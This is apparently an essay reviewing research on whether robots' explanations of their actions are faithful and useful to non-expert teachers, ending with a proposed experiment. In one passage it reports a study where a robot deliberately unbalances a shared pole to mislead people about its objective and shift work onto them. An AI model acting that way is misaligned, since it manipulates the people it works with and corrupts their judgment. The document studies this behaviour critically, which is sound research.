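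Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, avoid this risk for robot arms by training only the movements. Their robot writes the direction in which it intends to move and the point in the image where its gripper should end up. Training freezes the part of the network that writes and adjusts only the starting noise from which another part produces the movement. One reward compares the movement, rotation and gripper command with the written ones. The other uses a predicted image of the outcome, in which a detector locates the gripper:

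reward = exp(−*d*/τ),

where *d* is the distance between the gripper's predicted and written positions, and τ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. If *d* is 0, the reward is 1, and if *d* equals τ, it is about 0.37.

The robot can't earn this reward by writing more persuasively, since the training doesn't change how it writes. Measuring a distance also depends less on a judge's opinion. But the method applies only to measurable claims such as "move left", not to reasons such as "because the cup is glass". The predicted image can also be wrong, and then the robot might learn movements that look right only in its predictions.

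### What a robot in a kitchen would need

None of the five pairs involves a teacher. Suppose she asks for the blue jug, and the robot hears "blue mug" instead. It describes the mug correctly, justifies fetching it and brings it. All five pairs agree, but she gets the wrong object. A measure for a robot that people teach would have to compare its plan with the instruction, and its justification with the rules it has learned. If the robot says that glass goes on the top shelf during visits, someone has to check whether she taught it that rule.

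The check would need the labels that the robot's vision produced as well as the image. Otherwise, a robot that labelled a plastic cup as glass would fail for writing "glass" and pass for writing "plastic", even though "plastic" misreports what it perceived. If the network has no explicit labels, a probe would first have to recover them.

Judging the action is harder in a kitchen than on a road, because success can depend on a few millimetres or a slight change in grip. Force sensors and measured gripper positions would help where a camera can't show whether the robot is holding a cup or just touching it. Gemini's results on traffic don't show how well it judges a robot putting away dishes, so people would also have to label examples from kitchens, including enough mistakes for kappa to be meaningful.

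Even without these additions, a mismatch can be a useful warning. In Yu and colleagues' sample, 7 of the 26 paths that disagreed with the text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that agreed. A robot could pause and ask its teacher whenever its intended movement doesn't match its plan. But false alarms would often interrupt her, and the absence of a warning wouldn't prove that the stated reason is the real one.

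Testing whether the stated reason led to the action requires an intervention, such as replacing the written reason or changing the scene. Consistency checks could help choose which answers to test by discarding those that already contradict the action. The teacher can run some of these tests herself. If the robot says it put a cup on the top shelf because the cup was clean, she can hand the robot the same cup dirty and see where it puts it.

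## What a faithful explanation does for a teacher who is not an expert

Checking whether an explanation is faithful takes work, so it matters what a teacher gains from a faithful one. It might help her find the cause of a failure, predict what the robot will do, choose a better next lesson, or trust the robot to the right degree. An explanation can help with one of these without helping with the others. A teacher may learn that the robot mistook a plastic cup for glass but not know how to correct its vision, and she may trust a friendly robot without being able to predict what it will do.

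### Finding the cause of a failure

In the online study of 12 failed exchanges with Rosie, including the one about "captured" locations, the 64 participants described what had gone wrong and picked one reason from a list. Ramaraj and colleagues varied whether people could ask Rosie questions and whether they could use a display that listed the objects' properties and relations and could highlight, for instance, every captured location. They tested all four combinations.

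When a failure involved only ordinary terms such as colour, people without help found the cause 77.7% of the time. The table covers the failures that depended on a hidden definition or on a term that Rosie represents in an unusual way.

| Help available | Found the cause |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Display | 43.7% |
| Questions and answers | 53.3% |
| Both | 55.5% |

People did significantly better with the answers than with no help, whether or not they also had the display. The gain from the display alone was not statistically significant. This may be because the display marks the captured locations without giving the rule, so a viewer has to work out from examples that red blocks matter. Someone who asks "What is 'captured'?" gets the definition directly.

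People also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On these harder failures, the median rating without help was 4, although fewer than a third of their diagnoses were right. A teacher this sure of a wrong diagnosis may see no reason to ask the robot anything.

Since Rosie's answers were all correct, the study can't show how people would have done if Rosie had given a fluent but false definition of "captured". Even with both kinds of help, people missed the cause in 44.5% of cases. They were diagnosing a lesson somebody else had taught, and they did not have to teach Rosie anything afterwards.

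Explanations may help most when the robot is faulty. In another study by Gurney and colleagues, people searched buildings with a simulated robot that either worked well or had a faulty camera. The robot gave no explanation, stated how confident it was, or reported what two or three of its sensors had detected. With the faulty robot, people who received better explanations made better decisions. People rated the robot that worked well more favourably, but they did not necessarily perform better with it.

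### Naming what the robot is unsure of

A robot can also help its teacher by telling her what it has not learned. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who guides a robot arm to show it how to carry a mug of coffee across a table. She keeps the mug upright every time, but sometimes moves it close to a laptop and sometimes keeps it away. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the mug to think about it.

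The robot represents the goal as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the mug. Let φᵢ(τ) be the value of feature *i* over a movement τ, and θᵢ how much the teacher cares about that feature. The method assumes that she demonstrates τ with a probability proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)),

where βᵢ is how consistently she attended to feature *i*. If βᵢ is 0, that feature drops out of the sum whatever the value of θᵢ. The demonstrations then contain no information about how much she cares.

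To find and fill such gaps, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this variation with simulated demonstrations that either pursued or ignored the feature, and picks the set of features that the teacher most probably neglected. A language model can first remove features that don't matter for the task, such as the distance to a fork.
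3. It names the neglected feature, for instance by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.
4. When it learns from all the demonstrations, it relies on the new ones for the named feature and on the old ones for the rest.

Merker and colleagues tested the third and fourth steps with 12 people and a real arm. The participants rated their experience with robots at 4.2 out of 7 on average, so they were not complete novices. They all knew the four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from the laptop, and stay away from people. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot asked for them without comment. In another, it first showed how it would currently move, and in the third, it named the feature it was unsure of.

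The researchers had the robot learn a goal from each person's demonstrations, then scored how good the movements favoured by that goal really were, from 0 to 1. On average, the score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it said nothing and by 0.016 when it showed its movement. The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant but small, at about 4% of the scale.

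Most of this advantage came from the fourth step. When the robot gave all demonstrations equal weight, the score fell by 0.017 even after it had named the feature. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. So it is not clear that people gave better demonstrations after hearing the explanation. But the explanation made their demonstrations easier to interpret, because the robot could assume they had been thinking about the laptop. In the other two conditions it had no basis for that assumption, and people who had only watched the robot move often misjudged which feature it was handling badly.

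Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the effort people reported. Five people preferred it, five preferred to see the movement first, and two preferred a request without comment. Some who liked seeing the movement said it gave them something concrete to correct.

People could misunderstand even a correct explanation. When the robot said it was uncertain about the laptop, some people moved the mug as far from the laptop as they could. Others moved it closer than before, apparently to show what distance was still safe. The explanation identified the right feature but not what the robot needed to learn about it.

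The robot always named the right feature in this study, because the researchers had chosen which one the earlier demonstrations neglected. The weighting suggests that naming the wrong feature could mislead both the teacher and the robot's own learning. Suppose the robot says it is unsure about the mug's tilt when the earlier demonstrations actually neglected the laptop. The teacher concentrates on the tilt, which the robot had already learned well. The robot then discounts anything her new demonstrations show about the laptop and keeps relying on the old ones, which were uninformative about it. It also discounts the good evidence about tilt in the old demonstrations.

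### Predicting a robot and trusting it

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, measured trust and prediction separately. Their robot learned to open medicine bottles from 64 recordings of people wearing a glove with force sensors. It combined a planner that had learned the order in which people grasp, push, twist and pull with a haptic model that predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. The robot opened significantly more bottles with both than with either alone.

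The researchers divided 150 people into five groups and showed them videos of the robot succeeding once and failing once. Four groups also saw an explanation. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot to open a bottle. Finally, they watched a new video without any explanation and predicted the robot's next action from eight options. The table compares each explanation group with the group that saw no explanation.

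| Explanation | Trust | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's steps, shown live | Higher | Better |
| The forces on the gripper, shown live | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both displays | Higher | Better |
| A written summary after the video | No significant difference | Better |

The written summary listed the key actions, such as pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times. People who read it predicted the robot's behavior better than those who got no explanation. They did not trust the robot significantly more, so a designer who looked only at the trust ratings would have discarded a useful explanation.

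People's trust also did not match what made the robot work. On the bottle with the most complicated lock, the haptic model alone did better than the planner alone. Yet showing people the forces did not increase their trust, while showing them only the planner's steps increased it about as much as showing both. The planner's steps were a real part of the decision, but people who saw only those steps were missing the haptic model's part, and they evidently did not trust the robot less for it.

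The evidence on prediction is stronger than the evidence on trust. Five groups give ten pairs to compare, and a strict correction for ten comparisons would require a *p*-value below 0.005. The gains in prediction from the planner's steps (*p* = 0.004) and from both displays (*p* = 0.002) meet that standard, but the differences in trust, with *p*-values between 0.019 and 0.030, do not. Edmonds and colleagues also treat correct prediction as a second measure of trust, which is questionable because a person may correctly predict that a robot is about to fail.

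More trust in a robot is not always better for a teacher. Walker (2025), in *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, distinguishes making a robot transparent from making it trustworthy, and describes the aim as trust that fits what the robot can do. If a robot often mislabels plastic as glass, a good explanation should lower the teacher's trust in its labels.

Questionnaires may also miss changes in trust. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) gave people a second task while they supervised a robot, to measure how much they trusted it. An explanation affected trust at first, but the effect disappeared after people had seen the robot several times. Participants' survey answers did not show these changes.

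### The truth and the whole truth

Experiments with ordinary software have varied the quality of explanations more directly. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes an explanation's soundness, or how much of it is true of the system, from its completeness, or how much of the system it covers. On the causal reading of faithfulness, an answer has to be sound about its reasons and complete about the ones that mattered.

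Researchers gave 17 people without a background in computer science a playlist from a music recommender, with printed explanations. The recommender found artists through listeners with similar taste, then chose songs by a vote of 100 decision trees. Some participants saw a sample of the real trees, while others saw either a single tree fitted to imitate the vote or a tree that checked only one feature, such as loudness. These simpler trees were surrogate models, so the experiment shows how people react when an explanation describes a surrogate as if it were the system. The researchers also varied how much of the rest of the system they explained.

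People who received the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four best scores for understanding, and they trusted the explanations most. People who received sound explanations that left a lot out studied the complicated trees, had many questions, and got some of the worst scores.

For the group with the one-check tree and otherwise complete explanations, only the explanation of how the recommender chose songs was unsound, and nobody in the group correctly described that process in the final questionnaire. The explanation of how the recommender chose artists was accurate, and this group understood that part best of all the groups. The group had the second-best average score, but that is not good evidence that soundness matters little. With four or five people in each group, these results are suggestive at most.

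The same group gave the three lowest trust ratings. One participant could not understand why the explanation kept coming back to loudness. They were right to doubt its accuracy, but they also wrongly rated it as incomplete. People may therefore notice that something is wrong with an explanation without knowing whether a reason is false or missing. A robot that gave a different plausible reason each time would probably arouse less suspicion than one that always said "loudness".

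In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people rated richer explanations as more complete, but such ratings may be unreliable because a listener can't tell from an explanation alone what it has left out. Every participant in the playlist experiment at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they had a full list of what it used. A robot's teacher could similarly assume, for example, that the robot can feel whether a cup is warm.

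### When people can correct what they are shown

The music listeners did not train the recommender. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015), 77 people with little or no programming experience trained a program to sort messages into hockey and baseball. They had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible.

Thirty-seven participants could only label messages. The other 40 could also see which words the program used and how much each counted, and they could add or remove words or drag a bar to change a word's importance. The accuracy scores in the table combine two kinds of error and run from 0 to 1.

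| | Labels only | Explanations and word controls |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the program, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Accuracy with a small set of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

When the program could use only a small set of words, each correction by the people who saw explanations improved it about twice as much. However, people who simply labelled many more messages could train a better program if it was allowed to use every word (last row). Explanations are therefore most valuable when examples are scarce or slow to produce. Examples for a robot usually are, since a teacher can't demonstrate how to put away a cup 182 times in half an hour.

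The experiment provided the explanations and the controls together, so it can't show how much the explanations helped on their own. People who understood the program better also tended to train better programs, but the correlation was weak (0.28) and was calculated across both groups combined. Since the explanations and controls raised both understanding and accuracy, they could produce a correlation even if understanding did nothing to improve the training.

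The design let people change exactly what the explanation showed them, which many robots do not. If the word "player" misled the program, they could remove it. A teacher can do something similar with a robot like Rosie by replacing a definition. But if a trained network's explanation correctly shows that it reacted to a cup's blue rim, she cannot edit that directly. She has to find examples that separate the rim from the material, and she would not know to look for them without the explanation.

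Kulesza and colleagues recommend that explanations be sound and complete without overwhelming people. If a system is too complicated to explain accurately, they suggest building it on a simpler model rather than simplifying the explanation. A robot can also give a full explanation in stages. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* found that detail about a system's training data helped people reliably only when they could open it step by step. People felt more comfortable with summaries, though the summaries were not necessarily adequate. In conversation, a robot could give one reason first and let the teacher ask for more.

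### Explanations that are wrong on purpose

In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), researchers varied the accuracy of a self-driving car's explanations while keeping its driving the same. Participants' average confidence in the driving fell from 5.16 with accurate explanations to 3.68 with some errors and 2.84 with many, according to *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025). People also became less willing to rely on the car and less satisfied with its explanations.

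People use explanations to judge a machine's ability, even when its behaviour doesn't change. But their satisfaction fell as the errors increased, which suggests that they noticed the errors. A teacher would see no error in an answer such as "Because it is clean" about a clean cup.

Another experiment misled people through movement. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), 20 people balanced a simulated pole with a robot that was rewarded for getting them to do more of the work. The robot deliberately unbalanced the pole. Participants came to believe it had a different objective and took over more of the balancing. This shows that a false belief about a robot can change what people do, though the participants here weren't trying to teach it.

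Even good explanations can hinder people who are trying to learn. In *Let people fail!*, Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) asked people to work out how to run a simulated nuclear power plant. The 11 who worked alone learned more about the task than the 44 who could ask a humanoid robot or a computer what it would do and why. The robot and the computer gave advice as well as reasons, so the reasons may not have caused the difference. But a teacher who can always ask her robot "why" might likewise experiment less with it. Matarese and colleagues also cite their earlier work, in which explanations that built on what a person and a robot both knew influenced people more than accurate ones did.

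There is good evidence that correct explanations help people diagnose a robot's failures, and some evidence that they help people predict what it will do. The claim that unfaithful explanations harm the next lesson is still an inference from examples, because no published experiment appears to have given teachers false but plausible reasons from a robot and then measured what they taught it next.

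### An experiment on faithfulness alone

To measure that harm, researchers would need faithful and unfaithful answers that sound equally good. They could have two robots that act alike for different reasons give the same answer, which would be faithful from one robot and unfaithful from the other.

Suppose the teacher wants only glass cups on the top shelf. The "rim robot" has wrongly learned to put cups with blue rims there. The "material robot" has learned the right rule, but its classifier mistakes clear plastic for glass. Both robots put a clear plastic cup with a blue rim on the top shelf.

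| | "Because it is glass" | "Because the rim is blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Rim robot | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| Material robot | Faithful | Unfaithful |

Each sentence is faithful when one robot gives it and unfaithful when the other does. If one sentence is more convincing than the other, the effect cancels out in the comparison, as long as equal numbers of people teach each robot. The design also separates whether an explanation is faithful from whether it is true of the cup, which the car study did not do.

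The two robots need different lessons. The teacher has to tell the rim robot that rims don't matter, and show the material robot more examples of clear plastic. If she tells the rim robot that the cup is plastic, nothing will change.

The researchers would build ten such failures and randomly assign people without training in robotics to one of four groups:

- The robot always gives its real reason.
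- It always gives the other robot's reason.
- It gives its real reason for seven failures and the other robot's reason for three, in random order.
- It only states its action, in a sentence of similar length.

The voice and the delay before each answer would be the same throughout. After each answer, the researchers would measure the four outcomes separately:

- Cause: the teacher picks what went wrong from a list.
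- Prediction: she predicts where the robot will put several new cups. These include a clear plastic cup with a plain rim and a china cup with a blue one, which the two robots treat differently.
- Teaching: she gives up to three lessons, and the researchers count how many new cups the robot then puts away correctly.
- Trust: for each new cup, she either lets the robot act alone or pays a small cost to check it. She scores a point for leaving it alone when it is right and for checking when it is wrong.

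The most informative comparison would be between robots that give false reasons and robots that only state their actions. If the robots that give false reasons learn less from their teachers, then a robot with no record of its reasons should say so instead of guessing. If both learn equally well, teachers probably make up for the false reasons by trying things out, and faithfulness matters less for teaching than one would expect.

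If faithful and unfaithful answers differed as much as answers and no help did in the Rosie results (53.3% against 28.9%), researchers who took one diagnosis from each person would need roughly 60 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Differences in teaching could be smaller, as they were in Merker and colleagues' study, and detecting them would then require more people.

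The first version of the study should use robots with readable rules, because the researchers have to be certain of the robot's real reason. They should also bring the teachers back for several sessions, because the effect on trust that Rosenthal and Carter found disappeared with experience, and because a teacher who catches her robot giving one false reason may stop listening even when its reasons are true.
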